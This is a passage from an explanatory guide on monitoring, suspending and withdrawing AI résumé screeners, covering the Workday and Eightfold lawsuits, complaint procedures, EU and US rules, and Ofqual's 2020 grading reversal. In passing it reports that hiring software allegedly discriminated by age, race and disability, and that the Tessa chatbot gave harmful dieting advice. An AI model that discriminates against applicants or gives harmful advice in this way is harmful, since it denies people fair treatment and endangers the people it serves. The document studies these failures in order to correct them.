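If a screener follows a fixed rule, changing one detail in an application is an easy way to expose it. If the screener sometimes gives different answers to the same application, a single pair of results is weaker evidence. An employer that receives a complaint based on such a pair should submit both versions several times, for example ten times each. If the version with the older age fails every time and the version with the younger age always passes, random variation is a very poor explanation.

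### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to manage staff and applications. Derek Mobley alleges that its algorithms caused employers to reject him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disabilities. According to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), some rejections came within hours of his application. Such speed suggests automation, but not necessarily a scoring model, since employers can also automatically reject applicants based on their answer to a simple question about work permits.

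Workday calls the lawsuit "without merit", according to *Workday and Amazon's alleged AI employment biases are among myriad 'oddball results'* (Rogelberg, 2025). The company says its tools compare an applicant's qualifications with those the employer asked for but don't make hiring decisions, and that it doesn't train them to use or identify race, age or disability. If true, this would answer a claim of deliberate discrimination better than a claim of disparate impact, because other details can act as proxies for these traits. In their amended complaint, the plaintiffs allege that the tools took account of career breaks and medical leave, which can indicate a disability (HR Dive, 2026).

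The court has ruled several times on whether and how the case may proceed, but not on whether the software discriminates. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists the main decisions of 2026, and Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain the June 22 order in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

| Date | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Dismissed some claims and let others continue |
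| May 2025 | Let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over, so that they could join the age claim |
| June 1, 2026 | Let Workday withhold bias-testing data covered by attorney-client privilege |
| June 22, 2026 | Let claims under California law continue because Workday allegedly runs its tools from there, and dismissed one plaintiff's race claim, which she had added without permission |
| July 2026 | Refused Workday an immediate appeal on whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law |

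At these early stages, a judge mostly asks whether the alleged conduct would be illegal if it occurred. The June 22 order still matters to vendors. Maatman and colleagues, who work for a law firm that defends employers, report that Judge Rita Lin rejected Workday's argument that its liability under California law must depend on its customers' liability. A vendor could be directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf.

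More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In September 2026 the plaintiffs also asked the court to certify classes for race, sex, age and disability, which would let a few people sue on behalf of everyone affected. The plaintiffs argue that the case is too expensive and complex for individuals to bring alone (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*).

On November 10 Workday opposed those classes and asked the judge to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes both filings. Three features are in dispute. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight rates how well an application fits, and Fetch searches for past applicants. Workday says that two companies built them using different data and that each customer decides whether to switch them on.

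The plaintiffs reply that the same technology screened everyone. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* says their case rests on screening logic shared across employers, so one trial could settle whether that logic disadvantages particular groups. In 2025 Lin accepted a similar argument for the age claim. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she said common evidence could address the issue however much weight each employer gave the recommendations. She also allowed Workday to challenge the group after the two sides had exchanged evidence, and Workday is now doing so.

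Workday's objection has some merit, since the gaps in the pymetrics records also varied by position. But pymetrics built separate models for its clients. If a Workday feature gives the same résumé the same score for similar jobs at every employer, one answer could cover many applicants.

Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined the age claim. According to its filing, the applicants' statements cover 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. Applicants can't see which employers enabled a feature, so only records held by Workday or its customers can show who received a score.

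Workday also makes a weaker argument, that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer used the feature. If employers without the feature advanced 10% of applicants and those with it advanced 5%, nearly everyone in both groups would report a rejection, even though the feature had halved applicants' chances of advancing. The plaintiffs need selection rates to find a difference. Workday says their expert did not analyze age at all, because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it.

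The privilege ruling also means that an employer relying on Workday's assurance that it tests for bias may never see the results. Employers should therefore write into their contracts a right to the test results for their own jobs, or run the tests themselves.

Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. As of December 2026, no court has found that Workday's tools discriminate or ordered the company to withdraw them, and the tools remain in use. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* reports that more than 11,500 organizations use Workday's software, although the company says most of its customers have never used the feature that compares skills.

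### The class action against Eightfold

Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold, another vendor of hiring software, in California on January 20, 2026. They argue that applicants have a right to see and correct the information its system holds about them, a claim that doesn't require them to show that the software discriminates.

The plaintiffs suing Eightfold rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that covers credit reports and background checks. According to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026), they allege that Eightfold collects personal data from outside sources, some of it wrong or incomplete, and scores each applicant's likelihood of success from 0 to 5. They also allege that employers often discard low-ranked candidates before anyone reads their applications, and that applicants get no notice and no way to dispute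 the data.

Eightfold denies this. Its spokesperson told Reuters that the system uses only information from candidates or employers, and that "we do not scrape social media and the like", according to Jacobs's *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*. In its motion to dismiss, the company says it makes software that employers use internally and is not a consumer reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026).

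The dispute over where Eightfold gets its data is factual, and the company's records could resolve it. Whether a score made for one employer is a "consumer report" is a separate legal question, which could remain open even if the company proved that every item of data came from the applicant. In 2024 a federal consumer agency issued guidance that scores used for employment decisions are likely to be consumer reports, but the Trump administration later withdrew it.

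Eightfold moved the case to federal court in March. The judge cancelled a hearing planned for August and decided to rule on the motion using the written arguments. There was no ruling by early October 2026, according to Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late*, and none had been reported by December. The allegations remain untested, and employers continue to use the product.

A ruling against Eightfold would affect employers as well. Under the 1970 law, an employer that plans to reject someone because of a report must first give that person a copy and a chance to respond. Most employers do this for background checks, which usually come after a job offer. Mondaq points out that if scores count as reports, the same duty would apply to every automated rejection, including past ones. An employer that can't obtain the score from its vendor couldn't give the applicant a copy.

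Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have let people correct wrong data and appeal to a human reviewer where technically feasible. The state replaced it with more limited requirements in May 2026, before it took effect, according to National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026).

### A procedure for complaints

An employer can set up a way to handle complaints before these cases end. The applicant with six years of experience can serve as an example.

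When an applicant complains, the employer should record the complaint, the date, the job and the version of the system, and stop any scheduled deletion of the applicant's file. California requires employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years. The law firm Holland & Hart stresses that employers there may later have to explain how a tool influenced a decision. The employer should also tell rejected applicants that it used software and where to complain, since few people complain about software they don't know was used.

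To reproduce a challenged score, someone who was not involved in the original decision reruns the saved inputs on the saved version of the software. If the new score differs from the one in the log, the record is incomplete or the system is unstable. If the scores match, the reviewer compares the inputs with the original résumé and reruns the case with any errors corrected. The reviewer should then read the application without relying on either score, since the software can produce a bad score from accurate inputs.

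The employer should look for similar cases, because the misread dates may have affected people who never complained. Suppose it searches 3,000 applications and finds 150 with no recorded experience although the résumé lists past jobs. Of those, 90 fell below the cut-off. When the employer corrects the dates and scores the 90 again, it finds that 36 should have passed.

If the cause is unknown, the employer can compare the complaints with all applications. Suppose 12 of 20 complaints came from people who used the mobile form, but only 30% of all applicants used it. If using the form didn't affect whether people complained, 12 or more of the 20 complaints would come from its users only about one time in 200. The form is a good place to start, although mobile users may just be more likely to complain.

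**Correct.** The reviewer changes the applicant's result and tells her what went wrong. This has to happen quickly, because a reversed rejection is worth little once somebody else has the job. The employer also fixes the date reader and runs its reference applications again, since the repair could change other results. (What it owes to people rejected in earlier rounds comes later.)

The person handling complaints should report to whoever can stop the system as soon as two complaints have the same confirmed cause, or one search finds a group of people with the same error. One confirmed case is enough if a rule rejects people for their age or sex. They should not wait for many complaints, because only one of the 36 people in this example complained.

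The employer should count the complaints it upholds and dismisses, but it can't treat the share upheld as the error rate for all rejections, because people with a strong case may be more likely to complain. If reviewers overturn 10 of 40 challenged rejections, the share of all rejections that are wrong could be lower than a quarter. The random sample of rejected applicants gives a better estimate.

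An accurate record also protects an employer whose system was not at fault. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) describes two recent decisions showing that a discrimination claim can fail without the court deciding whether the employer used AI, but warns that such a case can still raise questions about what the screening involved. An employer that has kept the inputs, the system version and the recruiter's action can answer those questions.

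## Deciding whether to repair, suspend or withdraw

When monitoring or a complaint reveals a fault, the employer has to choose whether to repair, suspend or withdraw the screener. The public record of how other organizations have made this choice is skewed.

### Why organizations stop using a system

*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) studies abandoned AI systems, drawing partly on a crowdsourced database of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms. In October 2025 the database had 2,109 entries, and 143 recorded a response such as a suspension or withdrawal. Chappidi and Singh excluded 52 of these, mostly because the operator had only updated the system or later brought it back, or because no AI system was involved. In 77 of the remaining 91 cases (85%), the operator abandoned the system after deployment. Ethical concerns, most often about discrimination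 or privacy, contributed to 81 of the 91 decisions. A shortage of money, staff or computing power contributed to only four.

They also surveyed 28 people who build, commission or oversee AI systems. Respondents described 12 systems that their organizations had abandoned and five more that they thought should have been. Of these 17 cases, 14 involved technical problems such as poor performance or a lack of reliable outcomes to train on. Nine involved organizational problems such as changed priorities, nine involved a shortage of resources, and only three involved ethical concerns.

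The two sets of results differ largely because the sources collect cases differently. The database relies on public reports, so it contains deployed systems that somebody objected to. A company that quietly drops a model because it costs too much to run will rarely appear there. The survey covers some of these decisions, but it is very small, and Chappidi and Singh recruited for it through professional networks. Neither source can show what share of deployed systems get stopped. The 91 cases are about 4% of the controversies recorded in the database.

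Public explanations can also be incomplete. After critics objected that Stanford's language model Alpaca produced misinformation, the university's spokesperson cited only running costs for taking it offline, according to Chappidi and Singh. The public learned that Amazon's résumé scorer was biased but mostly overlooked its near-random recommendations.

The count also depends on what qualifies as stopping. Chappidi and Singh exclude HireVue, which repaired its product, but include Italy's program for assigning teachers, even though the ministry has used other software for later rounds.

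Most of the practitioners reported no set procedure for deciding whether to abandon a system. In one of the five cases that went ahead against a practitioner's judgment, the practitioner had warned the client that the software might invent facts. The client "favored an AI-integrated solution first", and the practitioner had no power to act on the problem.

### The order of the decision

An employer can avoid much of this by agreeing on a procedure for handling faults before launch. It matters that the procedure suspends the screener before anyone looks for the cause, because the search can take weeks and a screener left on would keep rejecting people.

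| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is harm continuing? | Suspend the score today, then continue down the list | Investigate with the score still in use |
| Does anyone know the cause? | Design a repair | Keep looking until a fixed deadline, then withdraw |
| Does the repair pass a test on fresh applications? | Continue down the list | Try again before the deadline, or withdraw |
| Does the repaired score predict better than a simple rule? | Put it back into use | Withdraw it |

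The employer doesn't need to be sure of a fault to suspend the score. Suppose a suspension would give recruiters 80 extra hours of reading, and a real fault would make the screener turn away 30 suitable people over the same period. In the earlier example of a random sample, finding one suitable person among the rejected applicants took ten hours, so making up for the loss of 30 would take about 300 hours. Suspending is then worthwhile if there is more than a 27% chance that the fault is real (80 divided by 300). Including the harm to applicants would lower that threshold.

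A repair is risky if nobody knows what caused the problem. The developer can adjust a model until the gap between groups disappears from the old data, as Amsterdam did with its welfare model, and then find a different gap in live cases. If the cause is specific, such as software that misreads dates, the employer can predict which scores the repair should change and check that it changes those and few others.

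A test of the repaired version needs applications that arrived after the developer finished the repair. The applications that revealed the fault are a poor test because the developer has probably used them to check its work. While the score is suspended, the employer can run the repaired version on everyone who applies without using the results in hiring decisions.

A successful repair only restores the screener's earlier performance, which may not have been very good. The employer should therefore compare the repaired screener with a rule that a recruiter could apply by hand, such as "at least a year of customer-service work". A simple rule is cheaper to run and far easier to explain to a rejected applicant. It can still disadvantage one group, so the employer has to check its selection rates by group as well.

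Comparing the score and the rule only among people the employer hired would make the score look less predictive than it is. Suppose that among all applicants the score has a correlation of 0.4 with job performance, while the rule has a correlation of 0.3 and is unrelated to the score. If the employer hires only from the top fifth of scores, the people it hires have fairly similar scores, so the score's correlation with performance among them falls to about 0.2. The rule's correlation is about 0.32, so it wrongly looks like the better predictor. In practice the score and the rule would be correlated, which would lower the rule's figure too. The employer can avoid the problem by including people the screener rejected in the comparison.

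The person with the authority to stop the score should be able to suspend it without anyone else's approval, including the vendor's. Restarting it should require two people, at least one of whom had no part in choosing the system, because whoever bought it has a reason to believe the repair worked.

### A screener with limits set before launch

Suppose an employer uses a résumé screener for call-centre jobs that attract 500 women and 500 men a month. It normally passes about 40% of each group. Before launch, the employer wrote down these limits:

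| Measure | Investigate | Suspend |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pass rates of women and men | Lower rate less than 0.8 of the higher | The same, with z above 3 in one month or above 2 in two months running |
| 200 reference applications, rescored after an update | More than 10 decisions reversed | More than 40 decisions reversed |
| A rule that rejects people for their age or sex | Any complaint that suggests one | One confirmed case |

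It would also withdraw the screener if no repair passed its tests within 90 days, or if the repaired version failed to find at least 10% more suitable applicants than a simple rule that let through the same number of people.

In May the vendor updates the model, and nobody rescores the reference applications. That month the screener passes 200 men (40%) but only 150 women (30%). The ratio is 0.75 and z is 3.3. If two groups of this size were treated equally, z would land beyond 3 in either direction by chance in only about one month in 370, so the manager suspends the score at the start of June.

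The employer then rescores the 200 reference applications. The new version reverses 46 of the old version's decisions, whereas two runs of the old version disagree on only four, so the update is probably the cause. The vendor finds that the new version marks people down for gaps between jobs, which are more common on the women's résumés, and changes the model to ignore these gaps.

In June, recruiters read all 1,000 new applications without seeing any scores. At five minutes each, this takes 83 hours, compared with 29 hours for the 350 applications that passed in May. The recruiters judge 300 of the applicants suitable. The employer also scores the same applications with the repaired version and applies its simple rule, which combines customer-service experience with availability for shifts.

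| | Repaired screener | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Women who would pass | 195 of 500 | 190 of 500 |
| Men who would pass | 205 of 500 | 210 of 500 |
| Lower pass rate divided by higher | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Suitable people among the 400 who would pass | 200 | 190 |

The repair fixed the gap between women and men, and an employer without written limits would probably have switched the screener back on. But the repaired screener finds only 5% more suitable people than the rule, short of the 10% the employer had asked for. The difference could also be luck. If the screener finds 60 suitable people the rule misses, and the rule finds 50 the screener misses, the test used earlier for reversed decisions gives 0.7, far below the 3.84 needed. The employer therefore withdraws the screener. If the screener had found 230 suitable people, the employer would have kept it as a repaired system.

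This comparison uses the recruiters' opinions as its standard, which may favor the rule because recruiters who like customer-service experience will tend to rate applicants who have it as suitable. If the employer has doubts, it can give a work-sample test to some of the applicants on whom the screener and the rule disagree.

The 10% is a business judgment, and another employer might accept less if the vendor charged little. What matters is that it chose the figure before it had seen the results or heard the vendor's explanation. Fixed limits have a weakness of their own, because a vendor that knows them can adjust its product to stay at a ratio of 0.81. The employer should still look into a figure that hovers just inside a limit. (The next section covers what it owes to the people turned away in May.)

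### People discriminate and make mistakes too

The most serious objection to stopping a screening model is that recruiters would then make the decisions, and they may be worse at it. Two large experiments are relevant, but neither compares a screening model with people reading the same applications.

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters analyzed the 83,000 invented applications mentioned earlier, which they had sent to Fortune 500 companies. They chose up to 125 entry-level jobs per company, each in a different county, and sent four pairs of applications for each job. One application in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other had a distinctively white name. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. The rate was 2.1 percentage points lower for applicants with Black names, at roughly 23% compared with 25% for those with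 white names.

Companies differed widely around that average. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that applicants with Black names lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 of the 108 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using the same 5% limit on false alarms as in the pymetrics study. Men and women were equally likely to hear back on average, but some companies favored men and others favored women. Applicants whose graduation dates implied an age over 40 had a contact rate 0.6 percentage points lower.

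The two contact rates give a ratio of about 0.92, close to the 0.90 that Bommasani and colleagues found in the pooled pymetrics records. Unlike the invented applicants, the Black and white applicants in the pymetrics records may have differed in ways that mattered for the job, so the similar ratios do not mean that people and software are equally biased.

The experiment also didn't isolate human judgment, because it recorded whether a company made contact, and some companies may have used software to filter applications before a recruiter saw them. Kline and colleagues found little variation between the outside systems that run companies' hiring websites, and concluded that screening algorithms were unlikely to explain the differences between companies, but algorithms could still have contributed to the average gap. The study covers only entry-level jobs and first contact, so it can't show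 who would have been hired or how well anyone would have worked.

Companies that called applicants from fewer phone numbers, a sign of centralized recruiting, had much smaller racial gaps. This is only a correlation, but it gives an employer planning a suspension a reason to have a small team review applicants' files using written criteria, rather than return the files to each local manager.

The other experiment tested software that interviews applicants. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment company filling entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. The company randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment research, the experiment covered 67,056 randomized applications,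 and the main results compare the 53,660 assigned to a human or an AI interviewer without being offered a choice.

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Chance of starting the job, relative to the human group | – | 18% higher |
| Chance of staying at least a month, relative to the human group | – | 17% higher |
| Survey respondents who reported discrimination based on gender | 5.98% | 3.30% |

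The software led to about ten more offers per 1,000 applicants, and the extra offers seem to have been useful, since more people also started and stayed. When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI. However, 5% of those assigned to it ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected 7% of the interviews. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as the human ones.

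Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions and the AI only asked the questions, so these results don't show that software makes better hiring decisions. The AI's interviews covered more of the required topics on average, which may have given recruiters better information. But recruiters who reviewed a human interview had always conducted it themselves, so they may have judged applicants more generously after reading a transcript than after talking to them. The discrimination figures are based on what applicants reported in a survey, so they don't measure whether men and women had the same chance of an offer.

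A month is a short time to judge a new employee. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel found no decline in the productivity of the people hired. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the partner company after the study ended, but the researchers had registered their plan in advance and the company had no role in the analysis. *Better Together* (2025), another field experiment on AI interviews, tracked who passed later interviews and who reported a new job within five months, but had no data on job performance.

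Both experiments support a narrower version of the objection. Unaided recruiters are not a neutral standard, so stopping a screener can make things worse, depending on the employer's own recruiters. If the call-centre recruiters had passed 40% of men and 37% of women in the silent run before launch, the June suspension would have advanced about 35 more women a month than the faulty version did, even though the recruiters were not neutral either. If they had passed only 28% of women, it would have advanced about ten fewer. An employer that never measured its recruiters' pass rates can't tell whether a suspension would help or harm women.

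An employer that suspends a model's score can also replace it with set questions, a simple rule or a short work sample, rather than rely on a recruiter's instinct. Jabarian and Henkel cite a meta-analysis in which interviewers were worse at detecting talent when their interviews had no fixed structure. The employer can also keep software that collects information for people to judge. A fault in a shared model affects every applicant, so it reaches more people than one recruiter's prejudice. It is also easier to detect and correct, but only if the employer is looking for it.

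### Duties to monitor and stop in the EU

The EU's 2024 AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. It divides duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, here the employer.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that a person can override its output and stop it |
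| 20 | Provider | If the system appears to break the Act's rules, immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the employers that use it |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyze data on how the system performs throughout its life |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities, in most cases within 15 days |
| 26 | Employer | Give oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if it may present a risk |

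An employer that suspends a system under Article 26 must also inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. The relevant risks include those to fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination. A large and persistent gap in selection rates could therefore trigger the duty, but the Act sets no threshold, so the employer needs to set its own.

The Act uses "withdrawal" differently from how it is used here, to mean keeping a system from reaching more customers. "Recall" is the Act's term for getting a system back from existing customers or disabling it for them. A provider could therefore withdraw a product in the Act's sense while employers that already have it keep using it.

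None of these duties applies to hiring systems yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027. Until then, employers in the EU still have to follow existing discrimination and data-protection law. Under Article 111, private companies' systems already on the market before the duties start will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

### State rules in the United States

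American states have shifted from requiring employers to monitor automated decisions to requiring them to inform applicants about those decisions. Colorado's 2024 law would have required risk-management programs, impact assessments and annual reviews. The 2026 law that replaced it drops all three, along with a general duty of care, and relies on notices and individual rights instead, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). The new law does not require employers to stop using a screener after a bad test result.

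The vendor must give employers instructions for monitoring the system and for meaningful human review, and must notify them of material updates, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026). With such a notice, the employer in the call-centre example would have known in May to rescore its reference applications.

An employer can't avoid Colorado's AI hiring law just by having a manager make the final choice. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) says the state's rules cover a ranking that the decision-maker reviews or that narrows the field. An October draft of those rules would have made employers pause a rejection, where possible, while they corrected wrong data about the applicant, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026).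 This came close to a duty to suspend, but only for that applicant's case. Under an earlier draft, an employer broke the rules if it could not explain how the tool had influenced a decision (National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act*, 2026). In practice, an employer under such a rule would have to stop using a score it couldn't explain.

Colorado adopted its final rules on November 19, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but enforcement may come later. The AI company xAI has sued to block the law, and a court order in that case bars the state's attorney general from enforcing it until 14 days after the judge rules on a motion from xAI. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) notes that xAI may never file that motion.

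According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), California's privacy rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. They let people opt out of some automated decisions, with an exception for hiring tools that work as intended and don't unlawfully discriminate. An employer that relies on this exception needs current evidence on both points, so it has a reason to keep monitoring. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, intended or not. New York City's yearly audit rule comes closest to an automatic stop, but only an out-of-date audit triggers it, not a bad result.

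Colorado's new law also voids any contract term that protects an employer or vendor from liability for its own discrimination through a covered system. An employer that sees a significant gap and leaves the screener running therefore can't use such a term to make the vendor pay for the employer's own violations.

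## Carrying out a withdrawal

Switching off a screener protects future applicants but does not help the people it has already rejected. In the call-centre example, the employer withdrew its screener after the June test, but the faulty version had turned away 350 women and 300 men in May, and their applications stay closed unless someone reopens them.

### What usually happens to past decisions

Chappidi and Singh studied why organizations stop using AI systems, while Johnson and colleagues studied how they do it. Johnson and colleagues counted 24 of 40 systems as abandoned, meaning that at least one operator had dropped them. Campaigns against the systems tended to go through six phases. Critics discover the system or its harm, gather evidence, publicize it and argue with the operator, which then decides whether to repair or abandon the system. The last phase, which the researchers call "death",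 covers moving away from the system and any attempt to remedy past harm.

Some operators withdrew their systems within days. A US charity for people with eating disorders shut down its chatbot, Tessa, two days after a user posted screenshots of its harmful dieting advice. When courts or government agencies forced a withdrawal, it took much longer, often years. Arkansas took three years to abandon software that had cut disabled people's hours of home care. In a similar case in Idaho, the lawyers spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time, about a year's work for one person.

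Most operators that abandoned a deployed system left its past decisions alone. Johnson and colleagues knew of no employer that had screened rejected résumés again, but Amazon's scorer was the only hiring system among the 40. Amazon says its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. The researchers also relied on public material, so they would have missed an employer that reread its old files without disclosing it. Their finding is therefore much better supported for welfare and child protection than for hiring.

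A few operators also offered redress to people affected by their systems. Idaho agreed to restore people's original care budgets. The Dutch government paid €30,000 to each family that an algorithm had falsely accused of benefits fraud. Arkansas paid $460,000 to the three people who had sued, but hundreds of others with similar cuts got nothing.

### England's exam grades in 2020

The largest correction took less than a week. When the pandemic stopped A-level exams, which decide university places, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, had schools estimate the grade each student would have got. A statistical model then adjusted those estimates to keep results broadly in line with earlier years. On August 13, students received the adjusted grades, about 39% of which were at least one grade below the schools' estimates, according to Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level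 students get teacher-assessed grades*.

Ofqual dropped the model on August 17. Taylor (2020) announced in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* that each student would get the school's estimate or the model's grade, whichever was higher. Some of the model's grades therefore stood in England, although Johnson and colleagues write that the boards rescinded all of them. Schools had the new A-level grades by August 19, according to the government guidance *Taking exams during the coronavirus (COVID-19) outbreak* (2020).

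Students received the correction without having to ask for it. Ofqual's *Changes to awarding of GCSE, AS and A level* (2020) explains that the change applied retrospectively and that students could get their new results from their schools. Ofqual had at first expected schools to appeal against wrong grades, but Taylor conceded that this burdened teachers and caused students anxiety. Appeals also help only the students whose schools make them.

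By August 19 some students had already lost their university places. UCAS (2020), the admissions service, counted 160,000 students in England whose A-level grades had risen. About 100,000 of them already had their first choice, and another 15,000 now met the conditions of a first choice that had rejected them. By September 11, 13,050 of those 15,000 (87%) had a suitable place, according to *Most applicants secure university places after A-level U-turn* (McKie, 2020). That figure includes students who took their second choice or a comparable course elsewhere, so it doesn't show how many regained the place they had lost.

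To make room, the government lifted its temporary controls on student numbers, according to Schools Week's *Universities agree to honour all first choice offers* (2020). It also removed the cap on places in medicine, dentistry, veterinary science and teacher training and promised extra funding, according to Bournemouth University's *HE policy update 20th August 2020* (2020). If a course was full, universities could offer students another course or a place the following year. Students who had already accepted a place through clearing, the system for filling vacancies, could keep it, according to the government's *Information for students about GCSEs, AS and A levels* (2020).

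An employer will find it hard to copy Ofqual's remedy of giving everyone the higher of two results. Ofqual already had a second assessment of nearly every student, made before the model ran, whereas an employer that lets software reject people usually has no other assessment of them. The remedy also works only if there is room for everyone who benefits. Universities could add places, but an employer with one vacancy can't appoint two people.

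The exam model was new and went out of use within days of its first results, so it had no earlier success to lose.

### The algorithmic imprint

Dropping the model did not undo all its effects. In *The Algorithmic Imprint*, Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022) interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers to study the international A levels that British exam boards run in Bangladesh, where the boards used and then dropped a similar model. The paper defines an algorithmic imprint as what an algorithm leaves behind in records, working habits and people's lives after its use has ended.

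The boards had asked teachers to grade each student and rank the students in each subject, with no ties allowed. Teachers did not know that ties were banned only because the model required a strict order, and some changed their grades to match their rankings. For example, if two students both deserved an A, a teacher might give the lower-ranked one a B. When the boards dropped the model, they used the grades teachers had already submitted instead of asking for new ones, so these changes remained.

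Some teachers had also expected the model to raise their grades, because Bangladeshi teachers customarily mark practice exams harshly. Any estimate that was low for this reason would have stayed low after the model was withdrawn.

Every teacher said they would have graded differently without the ranking. The interviews took place about a year or more later, and the researchers introduced the idea of an imprint before asking teachers to reflect on it, which may have influenced their answers. Ehsan and colleagues don't estimate how many grades the ranking changed. All 33 students' final grades were at least as high as the model's grades, so any remaining harm was smaller than the original harm.

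A hiring system can also influence records that remain after its scores are deleted. If recruiters saw a low score before writing their notes, the notes may be harsher than they would otherwise have been. An employer reviewing old decisions should therefore go back to the original applications.

### The steps in order

The table shows how the call-centre employer could carry out its withdrawal.

| Step | What the employer does | When it is finished |
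|---|---|---|
| Stop new scoring | Turns off the connection to the vendor and any automatic rejection emails | A test application gets no score |
| Switch to the manual process | Gives recruiters the written criteria and the extra hours they need | Recruiters are reading every new application |
| Find the copies | Lists every system, file and person that received scores | Nobody can sort or filter applicants by the old score |
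| Preserve the records | Saves applications, inputs, scores, versions and recruiters' actions | Someone has reproduced a few old scores from the saved material |
| Tell those affected | Writes to everyone the faulty version scored | Applicants know what happened and whom to contact |
| Review past decisions | Has people reread rejected applications without the scores | Every affected applicant has a result |
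| Publish the reason | States the fault, the dates and the number of people affected | The statement is on the careers page |

The employer should turn off automatic deletion on the day scoring stops, even though the full archive will take longer to finish. It should also save what it needs before the vendor closes its account.

An organisation needs a manual process in place before it has to withdraw an automated system. The eating-disorder charity had decided to dismiss its helpline staff and direct people to Tessa, so when it shut Tessa down, it no longer had those staff as the obvious replacement. When courts ruled against software that assessed people for care, officials had to train human assessors in a hurry. In June the call-centre employer needed 54 extra hours to read every application. If it has no spare recruiters, it can agree in advance to advertise fewer jobs or extend its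 deadlines.

Copies of a score are easy to overlook. Recruiters may have exported scores to spreadsheets or tagged people "not suitable" in a database of past applicants. Suppose a woman scored 41 in May, the employer stopped using the screener in June, and a recruiter searches that database in September for people who scored at least 50. She still won't appear in the results. The vendor may also hold a copy, as pymetrics did with candidates' game results.

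The employer should also check whether it uses the same software for other jobs. After the A-level decision, Ofqual asked organizations that had used a similar statistical process for vocational qualifications to review their methods, and some reissued their results.

The letter to applicants should go to everyone the faulty version scored, since few of them will have complained. It should give the dates, describe the fault in a sentence or two, and explain how to ask for a review or correct an application. The employer can also ask whether people still want the job, so that it can review those applicants' files first. It shouldn't treat silence as a lack of interest, because many people ignore messages from companies that rejected them.

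Few operators publish a useful explanation. Taylor apologized and admitted that the model had "caused real anguish and damaged public confidence". Ofqual's *Annual Report and Accounts 2020 to 2021* (2021) says that the approach "did not command public confidence". Both describe how people reacted, which does little to help others avoid the same mistake. An employer could instead state the fault, for example, "From May 1 to May 31 our software marked people down for gaps between jobs." An outside body can also give a fuller account. *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, by the UK's statistics regulator, reviews the grading models of all four nations.

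### Reviewing the rejected applications

Suppose a screener passed 600 of 3,000 applicants in one group (20%) and 900 of 3,000 in a comparison group (30%). At the comparison group's rate, another 300 people in the first group would have passed. Nobody knows which 300 they were, so the employer has to review all 2,400 rejected applications from that group. At five minutes each, that takes 200 hours.

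The review will probably not find exactly 300 suitable people, because that figure comes from comparing pass rates and the two groups may have differed in ways that matter for the job. The screener will also have rejected some suitable people in the comparison group, so the employer should reread those 2,100 rejections too, which would take another 175 hours. Rereading both groups also treats everyone the same way. Choosing which applications to reopen by sex or race could itself lead to a discrimination claim.

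An employer that can't read every application can sort them with a simple rule instead of the score it no longer trusts. Suppose 800 of the 2,400 applicants have customer-service experience and can work the required shifts. Recruiters read all 800 of their applications and a random 200 of the other 1,600, which takes 83 hours. If none of the 200 applicants is suitable, the employer can be about 95% confident that no more than 24 suitable people remain among the 1,600. If the sample includes several suitable people, the rule was a poor way to sort the applications, and recruiters have to read the rest.

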